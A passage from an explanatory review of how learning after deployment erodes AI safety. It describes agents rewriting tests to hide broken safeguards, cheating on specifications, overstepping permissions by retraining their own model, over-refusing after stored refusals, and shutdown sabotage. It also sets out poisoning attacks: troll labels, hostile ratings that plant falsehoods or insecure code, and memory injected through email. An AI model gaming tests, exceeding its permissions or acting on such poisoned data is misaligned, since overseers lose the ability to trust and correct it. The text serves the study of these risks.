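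The researchers had written these histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 71.8 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often such patterns arise in practice. In a separate simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, but then it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Regular tests could easily miss such a sudden change if they are far apart.

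The weights changed more gradually. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from automatic checks of its solutions. The researchers tested versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, and a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model trained on planning tasks it had generated. All became less safe on tests judged by purpose-built classifiers or, in one case, by GPT-4.1. The researchers checked two of the smaller models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and safety declined throughout.

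Absolute-Zero starts from base models, which have had little of the safety training that a finished chatbot gets, so they had fewer safeguards to lose. The Llama model had been through that training, and it seems a small computer-operating agent had too. The agent at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after practising on tasks of increasing difficulty it no longer did either.

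The study of tools covered programs that agents write and keep for reuse. An agent might write a program to unpack archive files, leave out a security check because the first archive is harmless, and later use the program on a malicious one. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, the second task went wrong 65.5 per cent of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. In another example, an agent's program for removing personal details from customer data deleted names and phone numbers. The agent then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

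The researchers also offered agents 371 versions of public software projects containing hidden malicious code. The best model rejected only 7.3 per cent. This result shows how poorly agents vet what they add to themselves but, unlike the memory results, does not show a decline over time.

A workflow is the arrangement of steps and model calls that produces an answer. Shao and colleagues used software that searches for better workflows, and ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming exercises with Qwen2.5-72B. The winning design drafted three answers independently and selected the best. With this workflow, the refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Simple probability gives nearly the same result. If each draft refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and the selection step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three drafts do:

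0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 per cent. Three drafts of the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows how a sensible way of improving answers can remove refusals without making any single draft less safe.

For memory, the researchers tried telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently. For workflows, they added a safety instruction to the selection step.

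| Measure | Before | After learning | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: misleading shortcuts followed | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions undid between a fifth and two fifths of the damage. When the damage was in the model's weights, a short round of extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Telling agents to check outside software before adopting it worked better, but Qwen3-235B still let through 31 per cent of the malicious projects.

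### Tests on 2026 models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) reports similar failures in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though most of its detailed results are for the Claude models.

In one experiment, an agent did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent noted this. The researchers then gave the agent a new session with the note and a simulated task where the stakes were much higher, such as changing where a $1.2 million payment run would go. Each scenario contained a reason to stop and check. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without checking less than 1 per cent of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent of runs, depending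 on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent.

The notes affected everyday tasks as much as coding. They also made agents skip checks they could have run without asking the user, although the user had objected only to being asked.

Liang and colleagues explain this as a loss of scope. Suppose acting without confirmation is appropriate in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. A complete note records both the action and its context, (act, c₀). A careless note keeps only the action. An agent that follows the complete note exactly never causes harm, while one that follows the careless note causes harm whenever the context differs, with probability

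P(x ≠ c₀)

If 30 per cent of later tasks fall outside the original context, the harm rate rises from 0 to 30 per cent, even though the note is still good advice for the task that produced it.

The agents often wrote careless notes. One by Sonnet 4.6 reads, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". An automated judge rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But better note-taking would solve only part of the problem. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of runs when they received the full transcript of the original chore instead of a note. A note's breadth also did not reliably predict how much harm it caused, so an auditor may not be able to tell from reading the notes which ones are dangerous.

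In another experiment, the agents worked through ten sessions in which a program was correct but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct but a safeguard in the program was broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Sonnet 5 hid the defect by altering the test in 3 per cent of runs without notes and 82 per cent of runs with them. Usually the agents rewrote the test to expect the faulty result, so fixing the safeguard later would make the test fail.

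ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. On these tasks, notes from the same ten sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 percentage points, and the rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models tested, rose from 18 to 19 per cent. The effect therefore does not consistently grow or shrink with a model's ability.

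Requests for kindness or for tough criticism also carried over into later sessions. After a user in distress asked for comfort, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. After a user complained about feedback that let mistakes through, Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. This resembles the over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues saw when they stored refusals. Models also apply cautious notes where they don't belong, so adding them to balance permissive ones may just produce errors of both kinds.

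The rates in these experiments probably overstate the danger in current products. Liang and colleagues loaded the note into every later session and chose tasks the note didn't fit, whereas many products retrieve only the notes that seem relevant. Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved notes that way, and in the before-and-after comparisons the success rate of attacks on them rose by at most 16 percentage points.

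Saved procedures, often called skills, carry a similar risk. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up an automatic script that also sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Much later, somebody asks for the standard set-up on a new project, and the agent sends that project's private files out too. In the paper's experiment, nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, so this is not purely ordinary use. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session. During those tasks, harm from the saved skills reappeared in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method.

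Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy more thorough than an added instruction. One program scores each skill for risk when the agent writes it, and another deletes or narrows the unsafe parts. In later tasks, the system favours skills with low risk and high usefulness, and it retires skills that keep causing harm. On one of the agents, this reduced the share of tasks in the new session that caused harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. The repairs sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, so the researchers built a second version that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it.

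### How new training overwrites safety training

When a system's weights change, it can lose its safeguards through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training degrades what a network learned earlier. The same weights help the system refuse a dangerous request and write a polite email, so adjusting them for emails can affect the refusals.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Let L_new be the loss on the new data and L_safe the loss on safety examples, such as harmful requests that the model should decline. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights θ a small distance in the direction that lowers the new loss:

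θ(new) = θ − η ∇L_new

where η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the safety loss changes by approximately

−η ∇L_safe · ∇L_new

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The step also improves safety if the sum is positive, but makes it worse if the sum is negative, because the two gradients then conflict.

In a model with two weights, where ∇L_safe = (3, 1) and ∇L_new = (−2, 1), the dot product of the gradients is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. A training step with learning rate η = 0.01 lowers the new loss by 0.05 and raises the safety loss by the same amount. If the training data contains no safety examples, the developer sees only the improvement. Many such steps could produce a gradual decline like the one Shao and colleagues measured.

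Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that another team has since replicated the finding on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Qi and colleagues later proposed that this happens because safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model usually continues the way it starts, so an opening apology usually leads to a refusal. Nearly all ordinary training examples start with an answer, so fine-tuning on them affects the same opening words that the safeguards depend on.

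*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites an experiment in which task training weakened safety more when it came after safety training than before it. In continual learning, task training comes last by design, unless developers repeat the safety training after every update.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates the loss of capabilities from the loss of safety. A model might forget some of its French and still refuse every dangerous request. It might also improve on every task its developer measures while its refusals become less reliable, which is harder to notice. Training a model on one narrow task can even change its character well beyond that task. Developers therefore cannot judge a model's safety from its usefulness scores.

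### Replay and distance penalties

Replay means mixing earlier training examples into the new data. If the mix includes safety examples with weight λ, each step follows ∇L_new + λ∇L_safe, and the safety loss changes by approximately

−η(∇L_safe · ∇L_new + λ|∇L_safe|²)

The second term is never negative, so it always pushes the safety loss down. In the two-weight example, |∇L_safe|² = 3² + 1² = 10, and the safety loss changes by −0.01 × (−5 + 10λ) per step. At λ = 0.5 the safety loss stops rising, but the new loss falls half as fast, by 0.025 per step instead of 0.05. At λ = 1 the safety loss falls, but the model learns nothing new. This trade-off exists only where the gradients conflict, and the degree of conflict may vary widely between real training examples.

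The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built from Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Super, calls replay simple and effective. The developers replayed part of Nemotron's original training data, which is public, along with examples the unmodified model had generated. Generated examples can also be used when the original data is unavailable, and *GR-SAP* (2026) uses generative replay specifically to preserve safety training.

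Replay protects only the behaviour its examples cover. It is also unreliable when the new training rewards harm. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, added safety examples improved the model's test scores much more than its behaviour. A developer who used those scores to check the replay would have thought it had worked.

A distance penalty works without safety examples. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's outputs depart from those of the original model:

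L_new + β × distance

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. A very large β protects the model's safeguards but lets it learn very little.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracked a safety score for Mistral and Qwen models as fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, moved them further from their starting point. How much safety they lost depended on both the distance and the original safety training. The paper's method changes that training to limit the damage from later drift, and models trained this way kept more of their safety score at the same distance.

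Developers calculate a distance penalty on a set of prompts. If harmful requests are rare in that set, a model can stay close to the original on average while its refusals change a great deal. Small changes can also add up over 50 updates if each version is allowed to drift a little from the one before. Measuring from the original model every time prevents this, but it also limits how much the system can ever learn.

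### Agents that retrain their own model

Replay and distance penalties help only if someone knows that training is happening. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes agents that retrained the model they ran on without being asked.

The experiment copied a setup that is becoming more common in organisations that host their own models. A single open-weights model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application had to translate plain requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test requests right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training software, and it could deploy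 a new version of the model.

In some runs the agent traced the errors to the model, fine-tuned it and replaced it. The application and every later session of the coding agent then ran on the new version. Agents proposed this more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models suggested fine-tuning even without any hint in the task or files, though they sometimes failed to complete the replacement.

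Irregular also examined how such updates can change a model. In one demonstration, the retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could reproduce it without access to the source. In another, retraining erased a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected everything that ran on the shared model, including services unrelated to the original repair.

Irregular built this system for the experiment and gave the agent every permission it needed, so the results do not show how often this happens in real organisations. But training and deploying a model are both normal engineering tasks, and a company could easily allow an agent to do each without considering the combination. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model, and evaluating and approving any model that results. An organisation that tests every new version it orders would miss this one, because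 its staff would believe the agent was only fixing a bug.

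## Whether learning on the job can change a system's goals

An agent that stops refusing dangerous requests has lost a safeguard, but it may still do only what people ask. A change in its goals would be more serious, because the agent could then cause harm that nobody requested.

A goal here means a tendency to bring about the same result in many situations, even when instructions or rewards favour something else. Suppose a purchasing agent learns over a year to order from one supplier because its prices are the lowest. If the supplier raises its prices and the agent goes elsewhere, the agent's goal was to buy cheaply all along. If the agent keeps ordering there and leaves the extra cost out of its reports, the company has some evidence that the agent's goal has changed, though an out-of-date note in its memory might also explain the orders.

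*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often skip this last check. (Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers intend.) Watching a model misbehave is evidence of what it does in that setting. To show why, researchers have to change the incentives, the instructions or the suspected internal cause, and rule out simpler explanations. For example, models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism seemed to be preserving themselves, but later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

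### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code framed as educational (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It therefore seems to have mattered that the user hadn't asked for the flaws.

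Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produced it. They asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. This is closer to how a deployed system might learn, because the model receives a score instead of an example answer to copy.

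In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time on prompts outside those subjects. Such rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5 per cent were. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data of any kind.

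Fine-tuning can also simply damage a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that all became less coherent and some less capable. Some wrong answers may therefore reflect lost knowledge. Susceptibility varied widely among the models, with no clear link to size.

### Persona, habit or lost safety training

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. A language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including villains. A villain would give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens the villain persona, including its other bad habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.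 Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the harmful training data, using the original model's internal activity. If h is the activity for a test prompt and c is the average activity for the training prompts, the distance is

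d = 1 − cos(h, c)

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and the later "evilness" of the answers averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the most distant prompts always got the least evil answers. Rewriting the same harmful content as code instead of advice cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Models that had merely received an instruction to act evil did not show this pattern.

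Two results suggest that fine-tuning does more than wear away safety training. Wang and colleagues found high rates of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

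Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a weakened safeguard, but it is not enough to show that a model's aim has changed. An aim should survive a change of wording or format, whereas this behaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data. The experiments also mostly scored single answers, which cannot show whether a model would keep pursuing one harmful result through a long task.

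### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass a trait to another model through data that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one copy of a model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, trained a second copy on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked it about its favourite animal. In one set-up where the animal was the wolf, the second copy mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers, against a baseline of 9 per cent.

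The effect depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin tables of numbers, r (the rank) is their width, and α scales the addition. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With so few numbers to adjust, the student seems to match the teacher's digits partly by picking up the teacher's other preferences. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, weakened at higher ranks, and disappeared when all the weights could change.

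Subliminal learning also depended on context. The student named wolves 98 per cent of the time when its standing instructions were the same in training and testing, but less than 1 per cent of the time when they differed. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. However, many products run under the same instructions every day.

Misalignment may pass between models more readily than a preference for wolves. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama students on harmless material from misaligned teachers that had started as copies of the same model. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time and the teachers 83 per cent. Students trained on the teachers' answers to a broad range of harmless prompts reached 58 per cent, even after a filter had removed suspect answers. Those trained on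 answers to maths problems reached 26 per cent. In another version, students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored how likely it would have been to write the same words. These students reached 67 per cent. Checking the text that a system learns from is therefore not enough if another model supplies the text or the scores.

Researchers in both lines of work chose the data and ran the training themselves. They did not study a system learning in ordinary use, and Wang and colleagues call their own setting artificial.

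### Workplaces that reward the wrong things

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, proposes three ways learning after deployment could change a system's goals: workplace incentives, reflection, and spread between copies of the system.

A developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but it doesn't choose the work that customers give an agent after release. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares agents to human workers. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. The argument assumes that agents will do much of their learning at work, that some workplaces reward misconduct, that agents will learn it there, and that they will then misbehave outside the job too.

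El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide the best evidence that agents pick up misconduct. They trained models to win over simulated audiences.

| Setting | Gain from training | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

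This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the dishonesty appeared in the work that the training rewarded, so the models could have learned only a sales technique.

The evidence that misconduct spreads beyond the job is much weaker. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main test for emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. A sales agent that misleads customers about one product might therefore mislead them about others without starting to falsify the accounts.

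The share of bad examples also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, broad misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. A workplace that mostly rewards honest work may stay below such a threshold. However, the toxic-persona pattern was already stronger when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, even though behavioural tests still found no broad misalignment.

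### Reflection that reorganises values

A person may start with ordinary moral intuitions, decide that most of them are special cases of maximising welfare, and then reject those that don't fit. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation. Subramani and colleagues think it could happen in agents. To plan well, an agent has to evaluate whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and it might come to evaluate its main goals in the same way, for example when honesty conflicts with helpfulness or when no instruction covers a situation. Developers also invite such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude will reach values that Claude endorses after careful thought.

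An agent with persistent memory can save its conclusions and build on them. This might lead to an improvement, such as greater concern for animals, or to an extreme doctrine that almost everyone would reject.

There is little direct evidence that learning on the job can change a system's goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a related possibility, that a temporary goal becomes permanent. The researchers told agents in a simulated stock market to reduce emissions until a threshold was passed, then return to maximising profit. The newer models recognised when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to complete the switch, which looks more like poor execution than a lasting change of goal.

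*Layered Mutability* (2026) examined whether memories reinforce a change in how an agent describes itself. After the researchers edited two sentences of the description, GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from the originals by 0.77 on a measure of text change. Adding 50 memories built up under the new description raised this only to 0.83. The measure compares wording and doesn't assess values, and the agent did not arrive at the new description through its own reasoning.

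A system that questions its subgoals may not go on to revise its main goal. An accountant can question every method a firm uses without questioning whether to work there. An agent might also write down a new principle and never act on it. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about what triggers value systematisation.

### Spread between copies

Copies of an agent that share a memory store or receive the same weight updates can pass what one learns to the others. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that values which favour long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give an agent a reason to shape later copies. In one of Mallen's examples, an agent that cares about the welfare of AI systems leaves notes encouraging future copies to care too,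 in a memory that people can't read. Even if such a value rarely arises, a single agent that has it could affect many others.

Several experiments show that behaviour can spread. In Menon and colleagues' stock market, an agent's drift from its assigned goal was

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B)/T

where A is the money in investments that serve the goal, B the money in those that work against it, and T the total. An agent with $80 of its $100 in the right place has a drift of 0.2. Told to maximise profit, the newer models stayed at or near zero for 30 steps despite messages urging them to put the environment first. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

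The form of a shared record may also affect how a model behaves after reading it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model with eight pieces of harmful advice in its prompt. The model gave misaligned answers about a third of the time when the advice was presented as examples of how to answer, but only about 1 per cent of the time when the same advice was presented as documents. A log of an agent's past replies probably resembles the examples more than the documents, so sharing such logs could be riskier than sharing reports about them.

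Behaviour can also pass from one model to another through training that changes the weights. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on a misaligned GPT-4.1 model's descriptions of itself. The copy became slightly more misaligned than the model that wrote the descriptions.

None of this requires a copy to adopt a new aim. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that a planted idea could spread through a small group of coding agents and divert them to unrelated goals, mainly through the text in their prompts and with constant reinforcement from one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), groups of agents settled into misaligned positions and stayed there, though each agent still behaved well when questioned alone. If clearing the prompt or leaving the group restores an agent's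 behaviour, its aim probably hasn't changed. Mallen's argument also depends on some agent first acquiring an influence-seeking value. The researchers in these experiments supplied the bad behaviour or the social pressure, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would acquire such a value unprompted.

### Bounded changes, character training and readable memories

Subramani and colleagues consider all three routes much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and unreadable. An update is bounded if it can't take the system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. If the system also stores what it learns as text, a monitoring program may catch a new goal before it does harm. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to sell the general public agents without such limits. But they expect others to release open versions, and they think the hardest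 research may require unbounded changes to the weights. Companies might then use their least restricted agents internally.

Storing what an agent learns as text is not a complete safeguard. In experiments with careless notes, Liang and colleagues found that a note's wording does not reliably indicate the harm it causes. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could spread everything it had learned without stealing any weights.

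Where weights do change, developers could repeat character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and manners, perhaps every day before redeploying it. The experiments in reversing misalignment are encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples from almost any task restored good behaviour, and that aligned teacher models repaired student models more completely than misaligned teachers had corrupted them.

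Rao and colleagues' model also seemed to recover after about 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Character training would also have to compete with whatever the agent learns during the day. Another post in the LessWrong series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, calls for methods that make a model's character much harder to override, even by direct fine-tuning.

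Persistent memory could also help people notice that an agent's goals have changed. An agent's memory shows what it has kept over months, while a frozen chatbot leaves only separate conversations to examine. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably harder to fake than what it says. An agent that remembers its past actions can also explain them better, if it is honest. An auditor could look for the note that led to the purchasing agent's orders, remove it and see whether the orders change.

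But notes can be misleading evidence about values. The careless notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments showed poor summarising, not a wish to escape supervision. If developers start training agents to write notes that pass inspection, the notes may become as easy to fake as the answers.

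## How the data a system learns from becomes corrupted

The flattering ratings and careless notes described in earlier sections came from ordinary use. Hostile users can also corrupt the data by planting false or offensive material in it. A system can even corrupt its own data without anyone intending it, because its decisions change what later appears in the records.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, and Microsoft took it offline. MIT Technology Review reported that the company blamed a "coordinated effort by some users", and people still cite Tay as the chatbot that the public taught to be racist.

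The evidence that Tay learned its racism from users is weak. Tay would repeat text on command, and a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database found that many of its nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed. This repetition isn't evidence of learning, because a program that never updates can do it too. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had "learned" from the hateful messages.

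Some of the offensive tweets by Microsoft's chatbot Tay did not repeat a user's words. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. But that reply could have come from text Microsoft had collected before the release. Showing that Tay learned it from users would require comparing its answers to the same question before and after the hostile conversations, and no such comparison is public. The case therefore shows that hostile users can make a chatbot say vile things within hours, but not that they changed how Tay answered other users.

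### Telling helpful users from trolls

Six years later, Meta was collecting conversations from BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot it hoped to improve with users' help. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) paid workers to assess users' messages for *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. The workers judged 31 per cent of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those, or about one in eight of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

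The researchers then built a test in which they knew who was lying. A small model learned to sort messages into safe and unsafe from 200 labelled examples from about 20 simulated users. The model's error rate was 4 per cent when all the users were helpers who labelled correctly, and 31 per cent when half were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels.

To filter the data, Ju and colleagues trained several models, each on part of it, and had each one predict the labels in the part it had not seen. Removing every example where the user's label differed from the prediction cut the error rate to 19 per cent. Removing all the data from users whose labels differed too often was less effective, at 23 per cent, because the trolls also supplied some correct labels. Combining the two methods worked best, with an error rate of 12 per cent. With perfect knowledge of the troll data, the rate would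 have been 8 per cent.

Only 54 per cent of the examples that the best filter removed were troll data. A filter that relies on disagreement with a model will inevitably remove some good examples too, because users also disagree with the model when they correct its mistakes, and the developer wants to collect those corrections.

Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of messages correctly, and users submit 1,000 labels, of which 900 are honest and 100 are deliberately reversed. Honest users disagree with the model on 90 messages it got wrong, and hostile users disagree on 90 it got right. A filter that removes every disagreement discards 180 labels, half of them valid corrections. It keeps 810 honest labels and 10 hostile ones that endorse the model's mistakes. Because all 820 match what the model already predicts, they cannot correct its errors.

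A user's record helps to separate corrections from lies. One of the methods that Ju and colleagues tested gives each example the score

score = αf + (1 − α)g

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between the two. Take a surprising label with f = 0.2, and let α be 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.55. If they average 0.3, it is 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.4, the filter keeps the label from the usually reliable user and drops the other. On the BlenderBot conversations, a version of this method found bad messages more accurately than judging each message separately. It would still penalise an expert who often disagrees with the model for good reasons, and a troll could escape a bad record by opening a new account.

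None of the filters helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe. Without a filter, these trolls raised the error rate to 21 per cent. Five of the six filters raised it further, by up to 17 percentage points. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the models had no basis for detecting the false labels.

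These were small models with very little data, and a current model would probably filter much better. But the more strictly a developer filters data by whether it agrees with a model's current predictions, the fewer corrections the model receives.

### Ratings that change a shared model

Ju and colleagues' trolls could write their own messages and labels. Users of a commercial chatbot usually control less, since they can only write prompts and rate the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* tested whether prompts and ratings are enough to train a falsehood into a shared model. The researchers prompted a model with 7 billion weights so that it sometimes stated a falsehood, and approved the replies that did. They then trained the model on 2,000 ratings, 10 per cent of them hostile and the rest from an ordinary dataset.

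One falsehood was that an invented animal existed. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose this claim 5 per cent of the time before training and 65 per cent afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share, so adding honest ratings gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, training with 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34 to 73 per cent. The researchers think this happens because the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on unrelated subjects don't push it back. If that is right, a chatbot with millions of users may not be much harder to attack than one with thousands.

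The attack was far weaker when the model answered in its own words, which is how people use chatbots. At ordinary volumes, the invented animal and the false news didn't appear in its open answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16 per cent of the answers contained the falsehood. The training method also mattered. The main experiments used one that trains on separate approvals and disapprovals. With another common method, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the model chose the false claim about the animal 11 per cent of the time in the multiple-choice test and stated it in 5 per cent of open answers.

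Insecure code was easier to plant. After the standard attack, 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open coding tasks switched off a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. The model could probably already produce this shortcut, so the ratings only had to make it more frequent. A developer should therefore worry more about hostile ratings that reinforce existing unsafe behaviour than about ones that teach a new fact. The experiments used small open models and did not filter the ratings, so they do not show how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

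### Poisoned memories

An agent that keeps notes can pick up false information without any training. For example, an email might falsely state that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the instruction as the user's preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has gone.

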